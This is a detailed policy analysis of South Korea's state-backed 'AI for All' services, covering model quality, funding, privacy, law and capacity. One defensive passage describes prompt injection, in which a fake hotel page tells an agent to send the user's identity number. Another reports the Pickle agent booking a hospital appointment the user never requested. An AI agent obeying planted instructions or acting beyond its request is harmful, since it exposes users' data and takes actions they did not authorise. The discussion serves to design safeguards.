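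A percentage like this means little without knowing the test, because good models score closer together on easy tests than on hard ones. Suppose a Korean service gets 72 out of 100 on a set of everyday questions, and a paid foreign one gets 80. The Korean service has 90% of the foreign score. On a harder test, the same two services might get 20 and 40, and the figure would fall to 50%.

When Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12.

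A model can score close to Claude and still make enough extra mistakes for users to notice, which matters when they ask about a medicine or a tax deadline. On the university's basic science questions, Kanana-2 had 96% of Claude's score but made about five times as many mistakes, getting 4.59% of the questions wrong compared with 0.88% for Claude.

The university's results suggest that 90% is plausible for some kinds of question. The seven shares in the table average 86%, but that average uses the best Korean model in each area, and no single service will have them all. On the October index, by contrast, 90% of the top score would be about 52, which is more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon achieved. The Korean services are very unlikely to be that good at coding and scientific research.

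The services could do better than the separate models because a service can search the web, send each question to the model that handles it best and use foreign models for up to 20% of its work. If the foreign models take the hardest questions, though, the 90% figure would partly measure the foreign models' performance.

#### Doubts about quality, and the ministry's answer

Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru said in August that neither the benchmark results nor the public's ratings from the second stage of the contest showed that the models were ready to compete with foreign ones. They would have to compete one-on-one from December, he said, so the most important thing was how much the companies could improve their quality by then.

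On 4 September, Bae said that AI for All would fail unless it clearly differed from foreign services, and that the companies should create AI services that did not exist before, 안 reported. To set it apart, he is relying more on agents and links to public services than on a better chatbot. By 25 November he had tried the service, and 안 quotes him as saying that it was better than expected and could compete with American services to some degree.

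This is a reasonable strategy, since a slightly weaker model that can obtain a certificate may be more useful than a stronger one that can't. But most of the agents won't be ready at launch, so for the first months people will mainly compare chatbots, the comparison that worried Kim. A minister's impression of a project he runs is also weak evidence of its quality.

The ministry could settle much of this with an inexpensive blind test. A few hundred people could put the same everyday questions to the three services and two or three named paid ones, then rate the answers without knowing which service gave them. The ministry could publish the ratings along with a count of factual errors. It already recruited a panel of the public for the contest in August.

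### A second, larger programme

The state plans another project to build a much stronger model. The project, called the frontier programme after the industry's term for the most capable models, is due to begin in March 2027 with a budget of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 0.8 trillion won is for training data. That would be about 20 times as many chips as SK Telecom used for A.X K2, and they would be of a newer generation.

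The government wants to invest the money as equity so that the public can share in any returns, and companies will have to match it with private funds. The government may set up a special company for this. The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). In September, the Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) described the more ambitious goal of a model on par with the global frontier.

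Ryu, the vice minister, said competition had entered a different phase since the preview of Claude Mythos in April. The ministry had to decide whether to keep dividing GPUs among rival teams or concentrate them. The companies in the contest told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooled resources.

That reasoning casts doubt on the contest, which the ministry had promoted as the way to build a world-class Korean model. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists, and wonders whether the contest would still be needed then. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state what the new programme should achieve and to avoid paying twice for the same data. Both commented in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

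Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected the explanation that the world had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy." The 95% target supports his argument, because a target defined by the leading models rises whenever they improve. The ministry should have expected it to get harder to reach.

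The ministry replies that the two programmes serve different needs. The frontier model is for national security and unsolved scientific problems, while the contest's models will increasingly specialise in particular industries. Bae argued in September that industry does not always need a huge model and should weigh cost, speed and security. The two finalists are still set to receive 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027. They can either join the frontier programme or keep developing their contest models for industry.

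Bae's argument about cost applies well to AI for All, because the three companies could keep using smaller models for most requests and add the frontier model for difficult ones.

The risk is that the best engineers will stop working on the models that the public uses. SK Telecom and Upstage supply the main models for two of the three services, and LG supplies part of the third. If the finalists put their staff and computing power into the frontier programme, AI for All could run for its first full year on models that improve more slowly than the foreign ones available on the same phone.

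## Links to government services, privacy and safety

The government hopes that links to public services will set AI for All apart from foreign chatbots. The science ministry and the Ministry of the Interior and Safety plan 46 public AI services with 27 public bodies, with 31 services due in 2026 and 15 in 2027. But on 15 December people will mostly get chatbots, and most of the agents that act on people's behalf will follow next year. Officials need that time because they have named several safety measures but described hardly any in detail.

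### The 46 public services

The services include tax advice, personalised health management, patent searches and electronic certificates, according to 김. People should be able to reach them through apps and messengers they already use.

Some of the work overlaps with an older programme. In June the science ministry presented plans for ten AI projects for everyday life, nine of them with another ministry or agency. The law firm Shin & Kim describes them in Shin & Kim's *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026). Four should open to the public in 2026:

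- **Tax:** answers tailored to each taxpayer, by phone or chatbot
- **Food prices:** the best place nearby to buy an ingredient, or a cheaper substitute
- **Children and teenagers:** a search for sexual exploitation material online, and for signs of depression, violence or running away on social media
- **Heritage:** explanations of historic sites in several languages and at different levels

The other six, which include advice for small businesses and advice on building permits, should follow by mid-2027. *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화"* (이, 2026) reports that NIPA plans to connect the ten projects to AI for All.

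A heritage guide would fit easily into a chatbot. The project for teenagers is more sensitive because it monitors what people post instead of answering their questions. A teenager might tell a chatbot about depression because no adult is listening. The published plan covers social media, and the ministry should promise to exclude private chatbot conversations from the monitoring before it connects the project to a chatbot.

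The interior ministry has its own plan to combine the Government24 portal, its notification service and its benefit alerts into a single "AI citizens' secretary" from 2027, according to 박 (2026) in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 'AI국민비서' 도입*. KakaoTalk already has an assistant with that name.

The state would then run one entrance to public services while helping three companies build others. This makes sense if each public body builds a function once and all four entrances use it. If every company builds its own tax advice, the public pays several times and users may get different answers about the same rule. Kim and Han (2026) reported in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* that the July plan had AI for All working with the existing citizens' secretary, which pointed towards the cheaper arrangement.

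### One certificate, from question to document

SK Telecom is developing a function that issues 83 kinds of certificate, 최 and 윤 report. It links Government24 with PASS, an app that Koreans use to prove their identity. The details may change, but for a parent whose child's new school wants proof of address, the process would probably look like this:

1. The parent tells the AI what the school has asked for.
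2. The AI works out that the parent needs a copy of the resident register, and asks whether it should show everyone in the household.
3. PASS asks the parent to confirm their identity on their phone.
4. The service sends the request to Government24, which finds the record and issues the document.
5. The parent checks the certificate and sends it to the school.

PASS confirms the user's identity but can't verify that the AI has chosen the right document. South Korea has two similar extracts from the resident register. One lists the household, while the other covers a single person and can include every address they have had. If the AI mixes them up, the school may receive an address history it doesn't need. The confirmation screen in step 3 should name the document and list what it will contain.

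That step is also a problem for SK Telecom's plan to serve people by ordinary phone call, because callers without a smartphone can't open an app. SK Telecom will need another secure way to identify them. Otherwise, the AI could explain the certificate to an older caller but couldn't issue it.

The interior ministry is building a similar agent. In June it said people would be able to get documents by voice around the end of the year, starting with the resident and land registers, 최 reported in the Electronic Times. The agent would build on AI Government24, a pilot service that suggests the right procedure and explains how to apply.

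The pilot opened on 9 March, and in about three months the ministry counted 28.48 million users and 30.46 million questions. That is barely more than one question per user, so either few people asked a second question or the ministry counted each visit as a new user. About 93% of users typed keywords, as they would in a search engine. Full sentences were somewhat more common among teenagers and children (10.8%) and people over 60 (8.7%).

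These figures show a lot of demand for help with official procedures, but give little evidence of whether people want to discuss those procedures with an AI. They also suggest that the new services should handle two-word requests well, since many people will type "resident register" and expect a document.

### What will exist on 15 December

The government's promises for the service have changed since the summer. In July the ministry told President Lee that the 2026 service would find benefits such as youth grants and apply for them for the user (정, 2026, *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*). In late November, NIPA said that the first release would concentrate on general services such as chatbots. Less than a week later, on 1 December, Bae still spoke of agents connected to government systems.

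| Function | Latest reported timing |
|---|---|
| General chatbot | 15 December |
| Help with questions about tax and certificates | Part of the announced service |
| SK Telecom's 83 certificates | In development in late November |
| Agent for benefits, using public data | 2027 |
| Agent for booking KTX high-speed trains | 2027 |
| The interior ministry's single AI citizens' secretary | 2027 |

Bae's statement and NIPA's can both be true if he was describing the finished project. A few simple agents could also launch this month, most likely for certificates, because both SK Telecom and the interior ministry have been working on them. But AI for All may not be able to file applications on the first day.

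The 31 services planned for 2026 don't show whether all three consortia will connect to government services by December 15 either. A public body can open its own tax chatbot that month without all three connecting to it by that date. 최 and 윤 report that in late November the science ministry was still negotiating access to public data with other ministries.

A funding shortfall could delay the agents further. 이 reports that the 2027 additions depend on NIPA securing extra funds. Train bookings also need cooperation from Korail, which has blocked the Pickle app. Korail may give a state-backed agent the permission it did not give a start-up, but it would have to treat the agent differently from other automated programs.

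### What each new power could damage

The possible harm from an AI service depends on what the AI can do. Park Yun-kyu, the head of NIPA, acknowledged on 26 November that officials had not given much weight to problems with agents when they first planned AI for All. He now expects the companies to offer stronger protection.

#### Tax advice

A chatbot can give wrong answers about tax even without access to anyone's records. If 5 million people each asked one question and 2% of the answers were wrong, 100,000 people would get a wrong answer, many of them shortly before the same deadline.

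Testers can find some of these mistakes before launch, but tax rules change, so the companies would have to keep checking. The chatbot should show the official rule behind each answer and the rule's date. For an unusual case, such as income from two countries, it would be better to refer the user to a tax official.

Tailored advice adds a privacy risk. For example, the AI may need family and medical records to say whether a user can deduct a parent's hospital bills. People should be able to ask questions that don't require personal data, such as when the tax filing deadline is, without logging in.

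#### Applications and payments

An agent that misunderstands a request may act before the user notices. For example, 이 describes cases in which Pickle phoned a hospital to make an appointment that the user had not asked for.

The obvious protection is to ask the user to approve each important step. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, studied 15 organisations in South Korea and abroad that develop or use AI, and presented the results to a council of the privacy regulator on 23 September. Choi reports that at these organisations a person usually gave final approval for payments, changes to personal data, transfers to outsiders and changes to access rights.

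Asking for approval protects users only if they read what they approve. In an online discussion the regulator held before a planned reform, 88% of 1,333 participants said they had seen repeated consent requests turn into a formality. People who join a privacy discussion may be more critical than most, but the experience is familiar. If an agent asks for approval at every step, users will soon approve even a wrong payment without reading the request. The agent should ask rarely, and when it does, it should show the amount, the recipient and whether the user can still cancel.

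Kim also described systems in which a separate program, rather than the AI model, controls whether the model may read or send personal data. Agents read web pages and messages written by strangers, and may mistake text in them for instructions. If a fake hotel page contains an instruction to send the user's identity number, the program can block the transfer even when the model tries to follow it.

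#### Health records

mt.co.kr's *Booked a health checkup and even got restaurant location recommendations* (2026) illustrates the hopes for health functions with an imagined restaurant owner in Seoul. He gets a notification with the results of a recent check-up, the further tests he needs, possible hospitals and available appointments. He books one, then asks the same AI where to open a second restaurant.

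This would be convenient and might get him to a doctor sooner. But a colleague could read the notification over his shoulder, and the AI now has information about both his illness and his plans to borrow or invest. Unlike a wrong booking, a leak can't be undone. The notification should show only that a result has arrived, and the service should keep health records separate from the data it uses for business advice.

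One user's consent doesn't protect other people's privacy. Pickle inferred personal details about users' families from the data those users had connected. A daughter who lets an AI read her messages may reveal her father's illness even if he has never used the service.

#### Location

AsiaOne reports that Bae told the Cabinet the service would detect where users are and offer them suitable services. This could help someone find an open pharmacy, but a location record kept for months can reveal where a person lives and works, and which clinic they visit regularly.

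The announcement didn't include any specific limit on location data. The user's district is enough to answer most questions about local benefits, and the pharmacy search needs the user's exact location only once. The services could ask for it then and delete it afterwards.

### How the services are being checked

Officials have mentioned six kinds of safety work. In the table, the information on the October inspection and the vetting of outside agents comes from 김, and the rest comes from later reports.

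| Measure | Purpose | What officials or companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspection, planned for 16 October | Examine the beta services and how the companies run them | Date and subject; the inspection was closed |
| Beta test | Find faults in use | Participants and some of the functions |
| Red team | Look for weaknesses as an attacker would | That it was at work on 1 December |
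| Response team | Collect the public's opinions | That the ministry was still forming it on 1 December |
| NIPA's talks with the three companies | Agree on privacy, security and limits on the AI's behaviour | The topics |
| Kakao's vetting of outside agents | Stop them from misusing data or harming users | The aim |

The beta test is the best documented, but the staff who took part are less likely than the public to paste in a relative's medical report or to believe a mistake about a benefit when it is stated confidently.

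The red team could make up for some of this. In July the science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published a guide to red-teaming AI, 방 reported in ZDNet Korea. Using that guide for AI for All would be an easy way to set a common standard. The ministry could then publish how many serious weaknesses the team found and how many the companies fixed, without explaining how to exploit them.

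The response team's reported task is to gather opinions, although its name suggests that it handles emergencies. If an agent starts sending applications to the wrong office at midnight, someone has to be able to switch it off within minutes, and public offices need a number to call. The companies may have such arrangements internally, but they should publish the contact details before any agent goes live.

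NIPA's talks do not appear to have produced a finished set of rules yet. Moon Jang-won, who heads its AI services division, said the three companies were sharing information on privacy, security and guardrails and discussing how to manage the risks. Sharing this information is valuable because a trick that fools one company's agent may fool the others. NIPA is also considering risks at the design stage and wants to admit outside agent companies only after the privacy and security arrangements are in place.

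Security was already listed as follow-up work when the project started on 4 September (Han, 2026, *'AI for Everyone' to Launch This Year*). Almost three months later, officials were still discussing it in general terms. That would be alarming if the agents were opening to everyone this month. Beginning with chatbots is the most convincing safeguard so far, because a chatbot without access to a user's tax account can't send anything from it.

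The public systems behind the agents need protection too. In July, Bae said the government would start using a Korean AI model to find security flaws in the public sector before the end of the year (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). The systems that will accept requests from AI for All would be a good place to start.

### Consent, storage and training

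The Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent. Other grounds include carrying out a contract and the company's legitimate interests (최, 2026, *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표"*). Health and biometric data generally need separate consent.

To book a restaurant, the service has to pass on the user's name and phone number, and the user's request may be enough to justify that. But a user who has accepted the general terms has not yet agreed to let the service use a check-up result to suggest a hospital.

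The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, wants to reduce consent requests for ordinary data and keep the separate request for sensitive data. It plans to present the reform in December. In the discussion mentioned above, 94% of participants said that clear notice and the right to refuse at any time mattered more than consent in advance. Fewer requests could help AI for All if the remaining ones concern decisions people care about, such as whether a partner company may see their medical history.

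Under the tender, the companies store and manage user data themselves and are responsible for leaks. It is less clear how long they may keep the data. Six of the 15 organisations in Kim's survey were unsure about the rules for keeping and deleting conversations and an AI's long-term memory. This uncertainty affects KT most directly, because Ieum Cube is supposed to remember users' interests and unfinished tasks.

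#### Can the companies train on conversations?

From 9 March 2027, soon after the launch, an exception in the amended privacy act will allow companies to develop AI with personal data that they have not anonymised or pseudonymised (replaced names and similar details with codes). The commission published draft rules for the exception on 23 November, 박 reported in the Segye Ilbo, a Korean newspaper.

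Companies would have to put someone in charge of the data and delete it when they no longer need it. For technology with a high privacy risk, they would also have to assess the dangers beforehand and strictly control access, according to 박. The draft also sets out how the commission will review and decide on uses of the exception, so developers would not automatically get access to every conversation.

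AI for All opens 12 weeks before the exception takes effect. A user who describes a divorce to the chatbot in January might want to know whether the company will keep the conversation and apply to train on it in spring. The companies should tell people this when they sign up, and let them refuse such use without losing the service. President Lee's idea of rewarding people who share their usage records makes this choice matter more, since someone short of money may find it harder to refuse.

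The companies should also explain that deleting a stored conversation doesn't automatically remove what a model has already learned from it. Removing names, addresses and medical details before training is much safer than trying to remove them from the model later.

### What the AI Basic Act adds

The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and to label its output. The act sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI, including risk management and human supervision. This category covers certain uses in areas such as health care, lending and eligibility for public services.

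A chatbot that recommends a museum clearly falls outside it. An agent that checks whether someone qualifies for a housing benefit comes much closer. The company could argue that its agent only fills in a form and an official decides. But if the agent wrongly tells a user that they don't qualify, the user may never apply, so no official would see the case.

Shin & Kim advises companies that handle tax or health data in public AI services to prepare for both laws. Neither law fully covers AI agents, and the science ministry is considering an amendment to the AI act that would define them.

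The hardest gap is responsibility for mistakes. For example, a user might ask Kakao's service for help with a grant, and an outside start-up's agent might fill in the form using a model that copies the wrong income figure. The user would lose the grant, and Kakao, the start-up and the model's developer could each blame another. Eight of the organisations in Kim's survey called this kind of question legally uncertain, more than for any other issue, and seven were unsure how much authority a user can give an AI.

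The tender makes the consortium companies responsible for errors, which gives people a starting point for claims. Users can't be expected to know which of several models read their form, so it would be fair to let them claim from the company whose service they opened and leave that company to recover the money from its suppliers.

The privacy regulator plans to publish a guide to agents and personal data by the end of 2026, based partly on Kim's survey. Kim asked for the guide to specify which tasks an AI may do without approval, what records it must keep and how companies should divide responsibility. The guide may appear after the three services open, but probably before most of their agents are available.

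The regulator also checks whether companies keep their promises. In November it reported on six services that had launched after its prior adequacy review, which works out privacy safeguards for new technology before release. Inspections, including site visits, found that all six had put the agreed protections in place, and one had cut the time it kept its main personal data by at least 75%, 박 reported in ZDNet Korea. A similar review and follow-up inspection would suit AI for All's health and tax agents, which will handle more sensitive data than the chatbots opening this month.

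## Who pays: free use, vouchers and a "data dividend"

The basic services should be free when they open on 15 December, because the tender requires it and the government has not announced a fee. But President Lee wants people to pay something, even if they get it all back, and to earn rewards for using Korean AI. His ideas have no prices or start dates so far.

Taxpayers will cover much of the cost either way. The science ministry plans to spend 250 billion won (about $190 million) on AI for All in 2027, mostly on renting GPUs. It is unclear how the companies would pay for the services without that support.

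### The disagreement on 1 December

Bae told the Cabinet that the main advantage of AI for All was free access to something close to a paid service. Lee answered that making it free was not very desirable. He said people undervalue free things, so they should pay, even if they later get the money back, and see that the service has value. He asked for a way to charge people without burdening them.

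Lee also worried that the companies would have no reason to try hard if they kept receiving a set amount for running the services. He added that the project must not fail, 최 reports.

His view of free things probably doesn't hold for software. Most of the country uses KakaoTalk, which doesn't charge for messages. A fee would also put the Korean services at a disadvantage against ChatGPT, which has a free version. Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru said in August that the first stage had to be free and that the companies could work out a business model afterwards, according to 김.

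Lee asked the minister to look into his ideas and did not announce a policy. The table separates them from what already applies.

| Matter | Status on 6 December |
|---|---|
| Free essential functions, without usage caps | The tender requires them |
| Charges or advertising for specialised functions | The tender allows them |
| State support in 2027 | The ministry plans 250 billion won |
| A fee that users get back in local currency | Lee's suggestion |
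| Vouchers for AI services | Lee's suggestion |
| Points for people who study with the AI | Lee's suggestion |
| A data dividend | Lee's suggestion; Bae mentioned mileage points |

The companies bid on the understanding that essential functions would be free. The ministry would have to change those terms to allow charges, which seems very unlikely in the nine days before the launch.

### What the state plans to spend

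The ministry had no budget for the project this year, so it lent the companies GPUs instead. From 2027 it plans to pay the rent on GPUs. Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, give the breakdown:

| Purpose | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Renting about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs | 170 |
| Direct support, 10 for each consortium | 30 |
| A shared fund for adding outside companies' agents | 50 |
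| Total | 250 |

The ministry intends to spend the same amount every year through 2030, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026). That would total 1 trillion won over four years.

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, reports that the budget kept the ministry's AI total at the 9.4 trillion won proposed in September. AI for All therefore probably kept its 250 billion won, though 김 gives no separate figure for it.

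The government also counts a 250 billion won project for public use of AI, one of the president's main campaign pledges, towards its citizens' participation budget, even though that budget is meant for projects that the public helps to propose and choose. The project makes up more than 80% of the 301 billion won participation budget for 2027, according to *국민참여예산 3010억 '역대 최대'…전국민 AI 활용에 2500억* (손, 2026). This year's participation budget was only 13.7 billion won.

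### Vouchers instead of a fixed subsidy

Under a voucher scheme, the government would give people coupons they could spend only on AI services. Each person would choose a service, and the company would exchange the coupon for money. Lee reasons that companies will work harder if they earn more when more people choose them.

Suppose the state has 30 billion won for three firms with 3 million users between them. It can pay each firm 10 billion won, or give each user a voucher worth 10,000 won.

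| Firm | Users | Income from a fixed subsidy | Income from vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 million | 10 billion won | 15 billion won |
| B | 1 million | 10 billion won | 10 billion won |
| C | 0.5 million | 10 billion won | 5 billion won |

Now C improves its AI and wins 300,000 users from A. If each user costs 4,000 won a year to serve, C's costs rise by 1.2 billion won. With the fixed subsidy, C's income stays the same, so it ends up 1.2 billion won worse off. With vouchers, it collects another 3 billion won and ends up 1.8 billion won better off.

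The example supports Lee, but the ministry's plan is already quite different from a fixed subsidy. Only the 30 billion won in direct support is split equally among the consortia. Kim Kyung-man of the ministry said in September that the ministry would very probably redistribute the GPUs from March according to how much people use each service. GPU rental makes up 68% of the budget, so most of the money would be allocated by usage.

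The equal payments are also too small to make a large company complacent. SK Telecom's consortium has 20 members, so an equal split of 10 billion won would give each member 500 million won.

Vouchers could give a company a profit, whereas extra GPUs only help it serve new users. Vouchers would also make inflated user numbers less of a problem, because a person can spend each voucher only once.

They have disadvantages too. In the example, A starts with three times C's income and can use it to get further ahead. Companies might also try to win coupons by offering gifts and phone discounts instead of better answers. Each resident would also get little, since the whole 2027 budget divided among 52 million people comes to about 4,800 won each, or 400 won a month.

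Lee's proposal also conflicts with Bae's statement to the companies in September that the project would promote cooperation under one brand rather than competition between the consortia. If coupons depended on beating the other two consortia, a company that discovered a way to mislead agents would have less reason to warn its rivals.

Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, told Kim that the state could crowd out private companies if it developed its own AI services for the public. He wants the state to buy commercial Korean services instead, so that start-ups have a sales record to show other customers.

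Private companies are building AI for All, so his criticism doesn't fully apply. But a start-up that charges for a Korean chatbot will soon have to compete with three free ones running on state-funded chips. If people could spend vouchers on any Korean service that met the project's standards, the start-up would have a chance to compete. Vouchers that people could spend only on the three chosen companies' services would make its position worse.

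### A fee that comes back as local currency

Under the arrangement Lee mentioned, in which users pay and get the money back, a user could, for example, pay 5,000 won a month for the service. The state would then give the user 5,000 won in local currency to spend at shops in their area. The company would earn a fee, a local shop would gain a customer, and the user would lose only some flexibility in how to spend the money.

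The state has paid the full cost. Refunding 10 million users 5,000 won a month each would cost 600 billion won a year, more than twice the planned budget. The state could offset some of this by cutting its direct support to the companies, which would then have income from fees.

A fee also probably wouldn't make people value the service if they knew they would get it all back. They might only notice the extra steps, which would be hardest for people who have never used AI. A cautious older person may refuse to enter a card number even with a full refund, and someone with little money may not want to wait for the refund.

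최 expects the discussion to include refunds larger than the fee. If users paid 5,000 won a month for a service and got 6,000 back, a person could subscribe to all three services, never open them and make 3,000 won a month. The state could require some use before paying, but then people would ask pointless questions to qualify.

If Lee wants people to see what the service is worth, a simpler way would be for the app to show each user every month what their requests cost to process and how much of that the state paid.

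### Points for studying

Lee also suggested that people who use AI for All to study could earn points and exchange them for local currency. This fits better than a general refund with the aim of teaching everyone to use AI, because the money would reward learning.

It is hard to tell whether someone has learned anything. If the points depend on time spent, people can leave a lesson running while they do something else. If they depend on an online test, people can ask another chatbot for the answers. A supervised test would be more reliable but would cost more than a small reward is worth.

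A modest version could work for beginners. A library or a KT shop could run a two-hour class and give people 10,000 won in local currency for attending. The teacher could confirm attendance, and rewards for 100,000 participants would cost 1 billion won. The classes would also reach people who don't yet use AI, whereas rewards for heavy use go mainly to people who already do.

### The data dividend

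Under the data dividend, users who agree to share records of how they use the AI would receive something in return for helping to improve it. Bae suggested giving them mileage points for their data, as 김 reported in ZDNet Korea, but did not say what people could buy with the points.

Both men had discussed similar ideas before. In June, Lee said that part of the excess profits from the AI boom should go back to the public through a new mechanism such as a basic income, the news agency News1 reported. Unlike a basic income, which would go to everyone, a data dividend would exclude people who don't use AI.

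On 2 July, Bae proposed returning tokens and profits to citizens. In his example, a person whose AI makes a useful contribution receives points or credits for AI services. He imagined this growing into a "token economy", 박 reported in the Electronic Times. But credits for AI would be worth little when the basic service is free and unlimited, unless the companies charged for advanced functions or people could exchange the credits for something else.

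#### What is a conversation worth?

Suppose the state set aside 50 billion won a year for a data dividend, and 10 million people each shared 20 conversations a month. The state would pay about 21 won for each of the 2.4 billion conversations, or 5,000 won per person per year. People would welcome the money, but it is unlikely to make anyone switch from ChatGPT.

A flat price would also not reflect how much each conversation is worth. A nurse who corrects a wrong explanation of a medicine may help developers more than a thousand people asking about the weather. To measure the value of one conversation exactly, a company would have to train the model with and without it, which would cost far more than the conversation is worth. It could instead roughly estimate the value of whole categories, such as corrections or questions in regional dialects, and pay more for the types it lacks.

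#### Fake use

Lee wants people who use the service more to receive more, which would also reward fake use. At 21 won per conversation, someone running a program that started 1,000 conversations a day would earn about 630,000 won a month. The state would pay for the chips used to answer it, and real users would wait longer.

The fake conversations would also make poor training material. If another AI wrote the questions, a Korean model trained on them would learn less about how Koreans talk. Companies could filter out obvious copies and limit rewards to one verified account per person. A monthly cap on rewards would help most, though heavier users would get nothing for use beyond it.

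It would be better to pay people for useful work than for using an AI service. A company could pay a sample of people properly to compare two answers or explain what was wrong with one. This would produce better data from fewer people, but it would be more like a part-time job than a dividend for the whole country.

#### Can people still refuse?

A dividend of 5,000 won a year would put little pressure on most people to share their data. At 50,000 won a month, someone behind on the rent might share conversations about an illness that a richer person would keep private. A dividend large enough to change behaviour would therefore also be harder to refuse for the people who need the money most.

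In July, the ministry official Lee Jong-geun said that the companies could use user data to improve their services if they had consent or had removed or disguised the personal details, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. If the companies can already use disguised conversations for free, it is unclear what the dividend would pay for. It would either pay people for data the companies can use without asking, or encourage people to hand over more sensitive conversations that include names and other personal details.

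Combining the dividend with a fee would be worse. If only people who shared their data got their fee back, everyone else would in effect pay for privacy. The ministry should rule this out before it designs any reward.

### Running costs and the busiest hour

If all 23 million current AI users switched, there would be an average of about 45,000 users per GPU. That average is a poor guide to how fast the services will be, because a GPU works only for the people waiting for an answer at that moment. The number waiting depends on how many questions arrive each second and how long each answer takes.

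Suppose 10 million people each ask ten questions a day, and each answer takes 15 seconds. If the questions arrived evenly, about 17,400 answers would be in progress at any time. If 15% of the day's questions came in one evening hour, the number would rise to 62,500 during that hour.

| Answers in progress per GPU | Even use | Busiest hour |
|---|---|---|
| 512 GPUs | 34 | 122 |
| 2,000 GPUs | 9 | 31 |

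One GPU can work on many answers at once, though each gets slower as the number grows. The figures are averages, since a model as large as A.X K2 has to be spread over several chips. The companies must have enough hardware for the busiest hour, which in this example needs 3.6 times the capacity required if use were spread evenly through the day, so much of that hardware would be idle at four in the morning.

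Agents will add to the load. If one request in ten became a three-minute agent task, the average request would take 31.5 seconds instead of 15, and the number of requests in progress at any time would more than double. The companies are due to add most agents in 2027, when they also hope to attract more users.

Gong Jin-ho, who heads AI policy planning at the ministry, said that about 2,000 B200s could serve 10 million users a day and that the budget was sufficient, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. By the same ratio, the state's 512 chips this year could serve about 2.6 million a day. If each of the three consortia reached its target of 5 million monthly users, with no overlap, those chips could serve about one in six of them a day.

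A launch can easily attract that many curious people at once, so the companies may need their own hardware from the start. The rented GPUs should ease the shortage in 2027.

Money Today puts the rent for a B200 at 6.6 million won a month. With 10 million daily users, the 170 billion won for GPUs is about 1,400 won per user per month. Cheaper Korean chips could reduce that cost. Baek Jun-ho, the head of FuriosaAI, wants them to produce 70–80% of the project's tokens, but the ministry has based its rental budget on Nvidia chips.

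### Life after the subsidy

최 and 윤 say one of the project's unsolved problems is finding a business model that can survive without state support. The ministry lets the companies seek revenue as long as they don't harm the services' public purpose. In August, 김 noted that no company in South Korea or abroad had yet settled on a revenue model suited to AI services.

The companies have several possible sources of income, and it is worth checking how much each would have to bring in to replace 250 billion won a year:

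- **Subscriptions:** If 5% of 10 million users paid for advanced functions, each would have to pay about 42,000 won a month.
- **Commission:** If a company kept 3% of each booking or purchase, users would have to spend 8.3 trillion won a year through the AI, or about 830,000 won each.
- **Advertising:** If every user saw adverts, each would have to bring in about 2,100 won a month.

Advertising looks the easiest option on these figures, and Kim Dong-hwan points out that search adverts solved a similar problem for the early internet. But a chatbot gives one answer, so adverts are harder to keep separate than on a search page. Someone who asks for help with rent should not get a loan recommendation that a bank paid for. The ministry could ban adverts in answers about benefits, health and debt, and require clear labels elsewhere.

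Charging commission suits the planned booking and shopping functions, but those will arrive gradually. The companies may also accept losses on the public services if the experience helps them sell AI to businesses, as LG Uplus hopes it will. That would be a reasonable strategy, but it would give them little reason to keep a costly free service running once the subsidy stopped.

최 reported that Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, described his July plan as "a state that organises the market". The state would take the early risk and then withdraw, leaving private companies and their customers to make, sell and use AI. Five years of support would be consistent with this plan if the government also said how it would tell that the market was working.

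User numbers alone don't show whether people would pay for a service, because millions may use it only because it's free. Charging would show this, which is a better argument for it than Lee's claim that people look down on free things. The ministry could test charging without changing the basic service by letting each company charge for one specialised agent in 2027 and publishing how many people pay and renew.
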